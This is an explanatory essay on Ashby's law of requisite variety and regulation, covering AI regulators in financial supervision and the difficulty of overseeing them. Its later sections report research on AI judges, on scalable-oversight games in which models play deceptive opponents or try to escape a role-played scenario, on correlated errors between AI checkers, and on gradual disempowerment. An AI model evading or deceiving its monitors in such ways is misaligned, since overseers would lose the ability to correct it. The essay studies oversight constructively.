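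Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that rarely had accidents despite dangerous work. Their paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes American aircraft carriers, where aircraft take off and land within metres of fuel, weapons and people. The ships have a strict hierarchy, but when flying is busiest, whoever has the relevant skill makes the decisions, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Crews train constantly and report their own mistakes. One organisation can therefore use central and local control at different times, provided that everyone has practised switching between them.

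This is a good answer to the claim that no organisation can combine the two, but it doesn't show that such organisations are safe from rare disasters. If a system has had no disaster in n years, and the risk is the same each year, the annual risk could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence), which is one in ten after 30 years. Carrier crews can also practise their work every day at sea, but nobody can cut off a country's power just to practise handling a blackout.

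Safeguards can cause accidents too. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts one near-accident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an American base in Duluth shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm at nearby bases. At one of them, faulty wiring instead triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

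### Fast but simple

The automatic regulators that work well have narrow goals, such as keeping a power grid at 50 hertz or two aircraft a safe distance apart. Their sensors measure something closely tied to the goal, and physics or a fixed rule determines the right response. When one of these conditions is missing, a regulator can work as designed and still do harm or fail to help. The selling program in the flash crash had the wrong goal, and Spain's load shedding relied on frequency when the danger was voltage.

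Like a circuit breaker, these regulators are much faster than people but no more complex. A TCAS advisory selects one of perhaps a dozen commands, which takes less than four bits, and a trading halt takes one bit, to stop or continue. A grid as a whole makes far more varied responses, but through thousands of simple devices, each controlling its own small part.

Engineers can test a governor against the physics of rotating machines, and TCAS against the geometry of two flight paths. No comparable theory gives the right price of a share, so a trading halt only pauses trading for a few minutes while people work out a price themselves.

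## Could AI regulators supply the variety that people lack?

Engineers can build a simple regulator when they already know the right response to each disturbance. Nobody knows the right responses for many social problems, and Ashby thought machines could help find them. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he wrote that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding." He saw little hope in looking for a cleverer leader, because IQ tests found few people above 150 and nobody above 200. The Romans had faced a similar limit on physical strength, which the steam engine later overcame but breeding stronger slaves would not have. A modern workman supplies about a tenth of a horsepower himself but controls a thousand, and an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

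### How a machine can select more than its designer

Ashby argued that selection can happen in two stages, in reply to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer built it to select. Suppose a man knows of two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, which is a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The secretary did most of the selecting, even though the man determined the result.

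In his book, Ashby applied this to regulators. A water bath that needs correcting 100 times a day requires 36,500 choices a year between heating and cooling, or 36,500 bits. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat provides about 36 times as much selection in a year as the builder put in. Twenty men might fail to control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but succeed if they maintain air conditioners that do it.

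This doesn't break the law of requisite variety, just as a crane doesn't break the law of conservation of energy. The crane driver can lift a heavy load because fuel supplies most of the energy. The extra selection also needs a source. In the 2,000 rooms, part of it comes from the people who designed the air conditioners. The rest comes from the rooms, because each air conditioner senses its room's temperature directly and no mechanic has to know it.

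Ashby's essay goes further, to problems that the designer cannot solve. His example is finding a way to organise society that keeps unemployment below 100,000, violent crimes below ten a week and every family's income above £500 a year. The machine would monitor these figures and keep changing the economy, drawing new arrangements from a random source, until all three were within limits. The designer would not have to think of the successful arrangement. Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the homeostat, which had to keep four needles centred. If someone disturbed its settings, it tried others from a stock of about 300,000 random combinations until the needles were stable again.

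The designer still has to supply the conditions, the means of measuring them, and the power to change things. The machine gets information about society only through its sensors, so it would also stop if the police merely recorded fewer crimes. Inflation could lift every family's income above £500 without making anyone better off, and forced labour could end unemployment, because the conditions don't include freedom. Ashby proved only that if the machine settles, it settles on something that meets the conditions. It will never settle if no arrangement meets them all.

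Ashby was more concerned about how long the search would take. With 1,000 settings of 100 values each, trying every combination would take far longer than the universe has existed. If each setting can be chosen separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take little more than a day. But a trial in a real economy might take a month, and 100,000 months is over 8,000 years. Ashby proposed searching in a model that runs much faster than the real system, as astronomers did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. Errors in the model can then make the result wrong.

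Companies train today's AI systems in a broadly similar way. People choose a measure of error and collect examples, and a program adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the error. Nobody could choose those numbers by hand, but the program doesn't have to try them at random. Small changes in the numbers usually cause small changes in the error, so the program can calculate which changes will reduce it. Ashby expected this kind of continuity to shorten the search. The extra variety comes largely from the examples, which for a language model are texts that millions of people wrote. A language model is therefore most likely to respond well to situations that resemble something in those texts.

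### What an AI regulator needs

An AI regulator is a system that uses machine learning to sense, judge or act to keep others within rules or limits. It suits work that needs more distinctions than a relay can make and faster decisions than a committee can make, such as looking for money laundering in bank transfers. It is too slow to replace the governor on a generator. The table uses the money laundering task to show what such a regulator needs.

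| Requirement | In the search for money laundering | What AI can change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Records of transfers and customers | It can read far more records, but cannot obtain those a bank withholds |
| A model | Knowledge of how criminals move money | It can find patterns across many banks, though less reliably for new methods |
| Responses | Questions, frozen accounts, prosecutions | It can choose and prepare responses faster, but adds no courts or investigators |
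| Goals from outside | How many honest customers may suffer to catch one criminal | Nothing |
| Authority to act | A law that allows someone to freeze an account | Nothing |

AI could advise on the last two, for instance by estimating how many honest customers a stricter limit would affect. Someone else still has to decide whether that number is acceptable.

Where people already have goals and authority, AI regulators could first help by reading more material than people can. Suppose a company's AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, exchange 70,000 messages in a day. At 30 seconds per message, one person would need 583 hours, or almost fifteen working weeks, to read them all.

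Another AI system can read such messages as they appear, stop the most alarming actions, and pass doubtful cases to people. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, express the requirement for overseeing agents as an inequality:

human variety × amplification ≥ variety of the agents' behaviour

If a monitor passed on one message in 100, people could read those 700 in less than six hours, an amplification of 100. Telukunta and colleagues want auditors to test whether a company meets this condition when its agents are busiest. But the inequality doesn't account for accuracy. A monitor that picked one message in 100 at random would save as much reading but miss 99 per cent of the messages that mattered.

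### What an AI judge has to see

Such a monitor's accuracy depends partly on the information it is given. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* for language models that check the output of other AI systems. They call such a model a judge, and treat it as a regulator in Ashby's sense when another system acts on its reports. They gave the same judge the same output twice, once alone or with limited context, and once with the material the output had to be consistent with, such as the article being summarized.

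In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system looked up three passages and answered that the passages did not give enough information. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets with existing labels or answers that a program could check. One of their measures is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 factual claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but scored lower without the document than the cheapest did with it.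 Even with the document, the judges had an average error rate of more than 20 per cent on this measure.

Giving the judge more material didn't always help. When it had only a news article, it wrongly flagged 31 per cent of the correct sentences in summaries of that article. This rose to 70 per cent when it also had a summary written by a person, apparently because it treated any difference from that summary as a mistake. But on questions with only one right answer, giving the judge that answer helped.

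In a second experiment, an AI system revised its work once based on the judge's reports, and a separate scoring program checked the result.

| | Instructions followed | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Reports from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| No report, only an order to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
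| Reports from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Correct report from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the first column, the uninformed judge's reports led the system to fix 90 requirements, about as many as it fixed without a report. But the system also broke 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 without a report. Likewise, in the water bath, a regulator that picks responses at random does worse than one that does nothing.

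The test was harsh, because that judge hadn't seen the instructions at all. In a milder version, it saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, such as length and format. Its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points. A different judge model did better when it had the material, improving scores in all three tasks, so a judge needs both the right evidence and the ability to use it well.

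These scores measure agreement with labels on pieces of text, or with a program's check of that text. They don't show how much fraud or injury an agency would prevent by using such judges, and they don't confirm Ashby's theory in detail. Kumar and colleagues, who work at an AI company, recorded their predictions privately before running the tests. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the standard they had set, and most of the numerical predictions they drew from the theory failed. There is better support for the practical finding that a checker needs the evidence and that false alarms do damage when someone acts on them.

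### What agencies do with AI

Agencies already have more evidence than their staff can read. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives about a billion rows of market data a day. At one row per second, it would take about 35,000 people working eight hours to look at them all. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* reports that the FCA regulates the conduct of roughly 35,500 firms and will soon supervise about 60,000 more for money laundering.

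According to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026), the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator" and is building tools to supervise the additional firms. Another of its agents will monitor around 9,000 small firms that report market transactions. The Competition and Markets Authority has a tool that scans public contract bids for suspicious patterns, such as the same few companies taking turns to win while the others bid too high. Investigators can use such a pattern to decide where to look, but they still have to prove that the companies colluded.

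Most of these are plans or descriptions of tools, and give no figures on harm prevented. Some of the best measurements are of an older use of machine learning, choosing whom to inspect. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel studied an American workplace safety programme that had chosen some inspections at random, which let them compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that inspectors hadn't visited. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that inspections could have prevented more than twice as many injuries if machine learning had been used to choose the workplaces where they would do the most good.

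In *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring* (2018), Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks estimated that, for water pollution, the same approach could find over seven times as many violations by sending inspectors to the facilities most likely to fail. But an owner who knows that no inspector will come has less reason to obey the rules. When Hino and her colleagues kept some chance of inspection for every facility and stayed within each state's budget, the estimate fell to about twice as many. Both results come from reanalysing past data, so an agency might gain less in practice once firms adapted. Still, they suggest that AI can make the same number of inspectors more effective by better matching their visits to the problems.

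There is more evidence about how quickly AI can help write rules than about the quality of the results. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the American housing department had used an AI tool to reach decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee said the tool had misread the law several times. The British government has reported more careful use of a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's comments on proposals. It grouped over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its work. Sorting comments is much easier than deciding what a rule should be, and it leaves that decision to people.

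### When the regulated have AI too

The banks that the FCA supervises can use AI too. In the corrected form of Ashby's law, AI adds to the variety of the agency's responses on one side of the inequality and to the variety of disturbances on the other. If both grow by three bits, the agency is as far behind as before.

The agency's position may even get worse. Suppose its software stops 99 per cent of fraudulent payments, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a gang makes 100 attempts, the chance that the software stops them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent. If AI lets the gang make 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.004 per cent. To get back to 37 per cent against ten times as many attempts, the agency would have to cut its error rate tenfold, from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

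A licensed bank, by contrast, takes on more risk with every extra attempt to cheat, because the agency knows where to find it and can fine it or take away its licence. AI is therefore likely to help an agency more with firms that it can identify and punish than with anonymous criminals abroad.

Much of the new variety won't come from cheating. A lender might use AI to write a different contract for each of a million customers. If the agency cares about every term, it has a million contracts to understand, but if it only wants to enforce a maximum interest rate, it can use the same test on all of them. As with the butler's guests, only differences that call for different responses add to the variety the agency must handle.

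A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that supervisors lag financial firms in adopting AI. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reports that firms were adopting AI at more than twice the rate of their supervisors, and that only two in ten authorities reported advanced adoption. The Cambridge researchers concluded that supervisors must adopt AI agents of their own to match the systems they oversee. However, these figures measure adoption, not how much either side has gained from it, and a firm that uses AI to answer customers' letters has not necessarily become harder to supervise.

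### What would tip the balance

Access to evidence may matter more than the quality of the agency's AI. In the Cambridge survey, only 24 per cent of authorities collected data on how the industry uses AI, and 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. The FCA can learn more through a scheme in which its staff help firms test AI systems (FCA, *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely*, 2025). The seven firms in the first group all volunteered, so the agency can't learn much from the scheme about firms that have something to hide.

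The records also have to contain the right information. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) gives the example of a bank with two AI agents. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a takeover, and the other is allowed to send messages to the bank's traders. A log shows that each agent did only what it was allowed to do, but not whether information from the documents reached the traders, which is what the law forbids. To show that, the record must identify the confidential information and trace where it went. Collecting more logs of the same kind would not help, however good the AI that read them. Janssen has planned an experiment in which experts would try to settle such questions using different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

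Some engineers would put the regulator inside the firm's own systems, as Rahul Chandel proposes in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. He describes a messaging service that sent two million messages a second but waited weeks for legal reviews whenever its software changed. If the software enforced the rules, it could block a forbidden action before any harm occurred. One reader objected that this lets the regulated company run its own regulator. Chandel replied that people would write the rules and handle difficult cases. That answers only part of the objection, because the company would still control the software that selects those cases. He gives no data for his claim that such systems are more reliable than manual reviews.

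Computing power matters most when both sides are searching for the same thing. A bank with enough computing power to test a million ways round a rule may find one that the agency missed after testing a thousand. But the agency can close a loophole for every bank at once. The agency also doesn't always need the largest models. When Kumar and colleagues gave the source documents to a small program that only checks whether one statement follows from another, the program found about as many errors as a large language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did badly on summaries, though, because it treated most paraphrases as errors.

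Better detection is of little use if the agency has no power to respond. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the agency was not yet asking for new powers over AI and that he wanted to make full use of its existing ones. But he noted that AI tools that give general financial information, rather than individual advice, are outside its remit. The agency might spot a harmful pattern in such a tool's answers within a day and still have to wait for Parliament to change the law. Even within its remit, the agency must let an accused firm respond, so an AI system that finds evidence in seconds may shorten a two-year case by only a few months.

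The remaining factor is how quickly each side adopts AI. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, 86 per cent of 196 respondents used AI. Of the 105 that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people still made and carried out. Firms face delays too. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), bankers and insurers reported that their risk departments were cautious about AI, partly because too few staff understood it. They also doubted that they could keep checking models in their usual way, by studying how each one works inside, as AI systems multiplied.

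Agencies in poorer countries may struggle most to keep up. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the launch of the Cambridge survey that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI. South Africa's financial conduct authority was still writing its framework for using AI responsibly in 2026, according to ITWeb's *FSCA builds AI guardrails as digital regulation expands* (2026). International banks and software companies operating in these countries can bring in systems they developed elsewhere.

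## Can people oversee a regulator more complex than they are?

An agency that uses AI to keep up with banks must also control the AI. If the banks' behaviour was too varied for the agency's staff, Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to imply that the AI's behaviour will be too. A second AI system could watch the first, but then someone would have to watch the second. The overseer, meaning whoever sets a regulator's goals, checks its work and can correct or replace it, would always have another system to watch. Telukunta and colleagues accept a strong form of this regress, holding that, by Ashby's law, human oversight of AI agents without technical help "fails structurally".

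### How much variety does an overseer need?

The law gives more reason for hope here, because an overseer has a different job from the regulator. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply by setting 2,000 valves once a minute, each to one of eight positions. That takes 6,000 bits a minute, ten times what a person handles at 10 bits a second. But the water board that oversees the system may care only whether pressure, purity and cost are within limits. A daily report that answers yes or no for each has eight possible results, or 3 bits.

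The board may need very few responses too. The disturbances it faces are the ways the AI system might fail. Suppose the system could fail in a thousand ways, but switching to a simpler control program is a good first response to all of them. The board then needs only one bit of information, which is whether to switch. Identifying which of the thousand failures occurred takes about 10 bits, but engineers can do that while the simpler program runs. Ashby's controller had the same advantage, since it needed only enough variety to specify the target.

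All this depends on having something to switch to, which is a problem for anyone who thinks society needs machine regulators. If people can't do the job without the machine, turning it off leaves the disturbances unregulated. The water board can fall back on a program that wastes water but keeps it clean. But if an agency's AI system stops fraud that no simpler program can catch, the agency may have to choose between keeping a bad system and letting the fraud happen.

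### When coarse results are not enough

Coarse measures can also miss the harm. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer-service staff with an AI assistant. By the company's account, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, down from an average of eleven with human staff. But service got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna could not have found the problem by counting conversations and minutes, but customers notice bad service, and the company could reverse its decision.

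Some harms stay hidden for longer. The water system might keep average purity within limits while a few old houses have lead in their water. If one house in 100 is affected, inspectors who test 300 houses at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in 10,000 is affected, their chance is about 3 per cent. They also have to know to test for lead.

Slow harms build up before anyone can measure them. Suppose an AI system approves 500 new chemicals a year, and one in 100 causes an illness that takes ten years to appear. By the time doctors see the first cases, about 50 harmful chemicals are in use, and replacing the system won't help people who are already ill.

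When harm is irreversible, the overseer can't wait for results and has to judge the system's decisions in advance. A water board can replace a lead pipe, but it can't repair the damage that lead does to a child's brain. Judging decisions in advance requires some of the knowledge that made the system useful, so the regress returns in the cases that matter most, unless people can judge decisions they couldn't have made themselves.

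### Is checking easier than doing?

People can often recognise a good answer they could not have found. Making a school timetable may take days, but anyone can check whether it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this with two older distinctions, between recall and recognition in the study of memory and between finding and checking solutions in computer science.

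*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three conditions that a check must meet. It must be sound, so that it accepts only what is true. It must take far less work than producing the answer. It must also be robust, so that an AI system trained to pass it can't succeed with false claims. The paper finds such checks only in formal fields, such as mathematical proofs, program execution and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges are not robust if a system is trained hard enough to satisfy them.

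An imperfect check can still help. In the paper's simulation, a checker chose from 4,096 random candidates using scores that correlated 0.5 with their true quality, and achieved half the improvement that a perfect checker would have. But the candidates did not adapt to the check. The paper also cites an experiment in which a model trained against a fixed, imperfect score. The score kept rising, but true quality peaked and then fell.

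Public decisions usually have some parts that are easy to check and others that are not. If an AI system produces a plan for evacuating a city, officials can check that no road has to carry more cars than it can hold, but they have no similar check for whether people will leave when told to. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that oversight takes little skill where an easy check exists but full competence where none does, and that people are most tempted to trust AI where there is no easy check.

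Language models are also not always better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* cites one study that found models no better at checking than at answering on one set of factual questions, and another that documents tasks on which models produce good work more reliably than they judge it.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success rate of oversight changes as the overseer becomes less capable than its opponent. They set language models against one another in four games, with one side as the overseer. They measured ability on the Elo scale, a chess rating system on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. The table gives the overseer's estimated chance of success against an opponent whose general ability is 400 points higher.

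| The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judge which side is right in a debate | 51.7% |
| Identify the secret villain in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Spot a flaw hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who picked sides at random would be right half the time, so the debate result is worse than it looks. All four figures assume the best number of intermediate overseers, each more capable than the last. The chances of successful oversight generally fall further as the gap in ability widens. More encouragingly, overseers gained more from extra ability than their opponents did in every game except the one with the hidden flaw.

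These percentages are a poor guide to how well a real agency would do. The games were simple, no people took part as overseers, and the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, behaved deceptively only because they were told to. Engels and colleagues observed only single steps of oversight and calculated the results for longer chains. Still, the results are evidence against the general hope that checking is so easy that a large gap in ability doesn't matter.

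### Can AI regulators check one another?

If more capable overseers do better, an agency could have several AI systems check each decision. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of harmful decisions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 per cent. But if the second checker misses 60 per cent of the harmful decisions the first missed, 6 per cent get past both.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 language models. In one dataset of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. An agency that compared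 two models' answers would not detect these shared errors, because the answers would agree.

Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they had different makers and designs. The agency's checkers might therefore become less independent with each upgrade.

Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. So a weaker judge may penalise a better regulator for correct answers.

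Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias when judges marked free-text answers. A judge from the Qwen family of models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. Across nine judges, models got higher marks when their mistakes resembled the judge's, even after adjustment for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies are from early or mid-2025, so the figures may differ for current models.

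Different models can still be useful checks on each other. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on a broad multiple-choice test, models of the same size from different families checked one another as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger checker helped on open-ended factual questions, and there was no clear pattern on arithmetic problems. An agency should test possible checkers on cases with known answers to see whether they make different mistakes, because models from different suppliers may still make the same ones.

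Without such tests, adding AI checkers could make matters worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns of false confidence, in which the share of work that seems to have passed a check holds steady while more errors get through. A long chain of overseers is also less reliable than each overseer in it. If each of five overseers works 90 per cent of the time, and they fail independently, all five work only 59 per cent of the time. Even with such a chain, somebody has to decide what the last overseer checks for.

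### Can people keep the goals and delegate the means?

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore be in control without directing every action, as a shepherd with a dog controls a flock without directing each sheep. On this view, people could let machines make most decisions and still be in control, as long as the machines serve people's goals and people can change those goals.

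Chin and colleagues arrange goals in levels, from day-to-day operations at the bottom, through tactics and strategy, to ideals at the top. They would let AI help set goals for operations, because people can soon see whether an operational decision worked. Strategic decisions can take years to test, and organisations make them too rarely to give AI many examples to learn from. Chin and colleagues suggest that AI may have to supply analysis for these decisions without proposing the goals.

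Delegation involves a trade-off, as it did with the delivery drivers' discretion, because rules that keep a machine close to its overseer's goals usually reduce its effective variety. Suppose a bank supervisor's AI system is allowed to freeze an account for two days but not to close it. This limit reduces the lasting damage the system can do, but it also lets a criminal wait until the freeze ends. An overseer who wants the full benefit of a complex regulator has to accept more risk from it.

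Goals and means are also hard to separate. Chin and colleagues point out that the level of a goal depends on a person's perspective. Hiring a driver is routine for a delivery company, but taking the job may be a major decision for the driver. Similarly, a health ministry might set a target for average waiting times and treat the order of the waiting list as a means. For patients, that order determines whose pain is given priority. The ministry would have to examine the means closely enough to find such choices, which would use some of the variety it hoped to save.

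The division is harder still for humanity as a whole, which Chin and colleagues treat as the largest entity that can have or lose control. Humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control system that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people and many institutions. Yet it can still regulate. The ozone layer, for example, has begun to recover since the Montreal Protocol. Chin and colleagues think the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may even be an advantage when AI influences humanity's goals, because it gives people time to find out whether a new goal is good for them.

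AI can also change what people want. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes. The shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. If a regulator can influence what its overseers want, their approval is weak evidence that they are in control. Some writers fear that many small, sensible delegations could add up to a loss of control, which they call gradual disempowerment.

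Chin and colleagues don't expect anyone to avoid every loss of control. Companies damage goods and governments lose elections, and both usually recover. Chin and colleagues think people should aim for failures they can recover from, with other systems ready to take over. People would then face the same problem as the water board, which needed something to switch to.

### How well do people oversee machines?

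Governments often rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the task and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit the plan for democratic review.

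One reason for the poor results is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking carefully. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in a simulated flight task in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out and followed its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such research in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

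More reviewers may not help either. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea for a tumbler the company called a "tank". The promotion ran in May 2026, on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre of pro-democracy protesters. Many people thought its slogan mocked the victims, and the company dismissed the chief executive. According to the company's investigation, an AI tool had allegedly produced the slogan. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and staff reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

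Careless approval is easy to miss because it usually gives the right result. If an AI system is right in 98 per cent of cases, a clerk who approves everything unread is also right in 98 per cent. A colleague who reads every case will be slower and will sometimes overrule the system when it was right. A manager who sees only speed and overall accuracy might promote the careless clerk instead of the careful one.

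Overseers can also lose the skills they need, as Bainbridge warned about operators in automated plants. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which some people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. These people then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant.

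Hospitals show signs of the same effect. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the drop. If the doctors' skill did decline, they were also becoming worse at noticing what the AI missed.

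People don't always lose skills by working with AI. Chin and colleagues report a study by Randazzo and colleagues (2025) of management consultants. Consultants who questioned the AI's output, or used it only for selected parts of a task, gained skills, while those who handed the AI both the analysis and the evaluation did not.

Newcomers may be more at risk than experts, because they still have to acquire the judgement that experts already have. *Ascertaining Learning* argues that the competence needed to oversee AI is the kind that studying with AI is least likely to build. Students may not notice that they lack it, because their confidence in their understanding of technical material is only weakly related to how well they understand it.

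### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and to stop it. They should stay aware of automation bias as well.

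These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and some papers still give that date, including the one by Telukunta and colleagues from 12 August. But a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus came into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

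Article 14 mostly covers what overseers must be able to do, and it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, making people aware of automation bias will not do much to prevent it. A company could therefore give its staff a stop button, a manual and a training course, and still have overseers who approve nearly everything.

It may also be hard to prove afterwards that anyone could have stepped in. Janssen points out that an ordinary log doesn't show whether a person had the authority to stop an action and enough time to use it. If the system acts two seconds after raising an alarm, even a working stop button is useless. Janssen argues that the record has to include who held authority at that moment and how long they had to act.

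### Independent audits

Outside auditors could test companies' oversight so that the companies don't have to be trusted to judge it themselves. Several moves in 2026 were in this direction, including Illinois's SB 315. In September, US President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for an external auditor, although the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so.

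How often auditors check matters as well as who they are. Janssen argues that a one-off audit is not enough on its own to oversee AI agents, because they keep choosing new courses of action after it ends. Evaluators inside a company could watch continuously, but they might grow close to the people they are supposed to check. Occasional audits are better for things that change slowly, such as whether staff have the authority to shut a system down.

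Auditors face the regress too, but they can test an overseer without understanding the whole regulator. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures their screeners see. An auditor could plant 200 known errors among an agency's cases and count how many the overseers catch. If they catch 150, their true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 69 and 81 per cent. The auditor needs to know the right answers to only those 200 cases, but doesn't learn how well the overseers catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

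## What are the political risks of giving regulation to machines?

An AI regulator could pass every test an auditor sets and still be politically dangerous. Even if it catches tax evaders, keeps the water clean and does what its overseers ask, the people it governs may be unable to question its decisions or find anyone who takes responsibility for them. It may also give its owners too much power, or become so necessary that nobody dares to switch it off.

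### Do people have to understand the rules they live under?

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* argues that even accurate automated decisions can lack legitimacy, which gives a government the right to make people obey. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit how people can take part in them, even if machines never seize power.

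Danaher separates two complaints about regulatory machines. One is that they collect people's data covertly, which privacy law can address. The other is that they are opaque. People couldn't follow the machines' reasoning even if everyone had agreed to hand over their data.

Danaher builds on an argument by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If a decision's legitimacy depends on good results, and some group reaches them more reliably than everyone else, that group should apparently rule. Estlund objects that a government owes the people it coerces reasons they can understand. Danaher applies this objection to algorithms, arguing that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder.

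Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where a program puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the program's directions. Similarly, a taxpayer might know only that a program picks out likely tax evaders. Danaher thinks a taxpayer the program selects must be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to her selection, though she doesn't need every technical detail.

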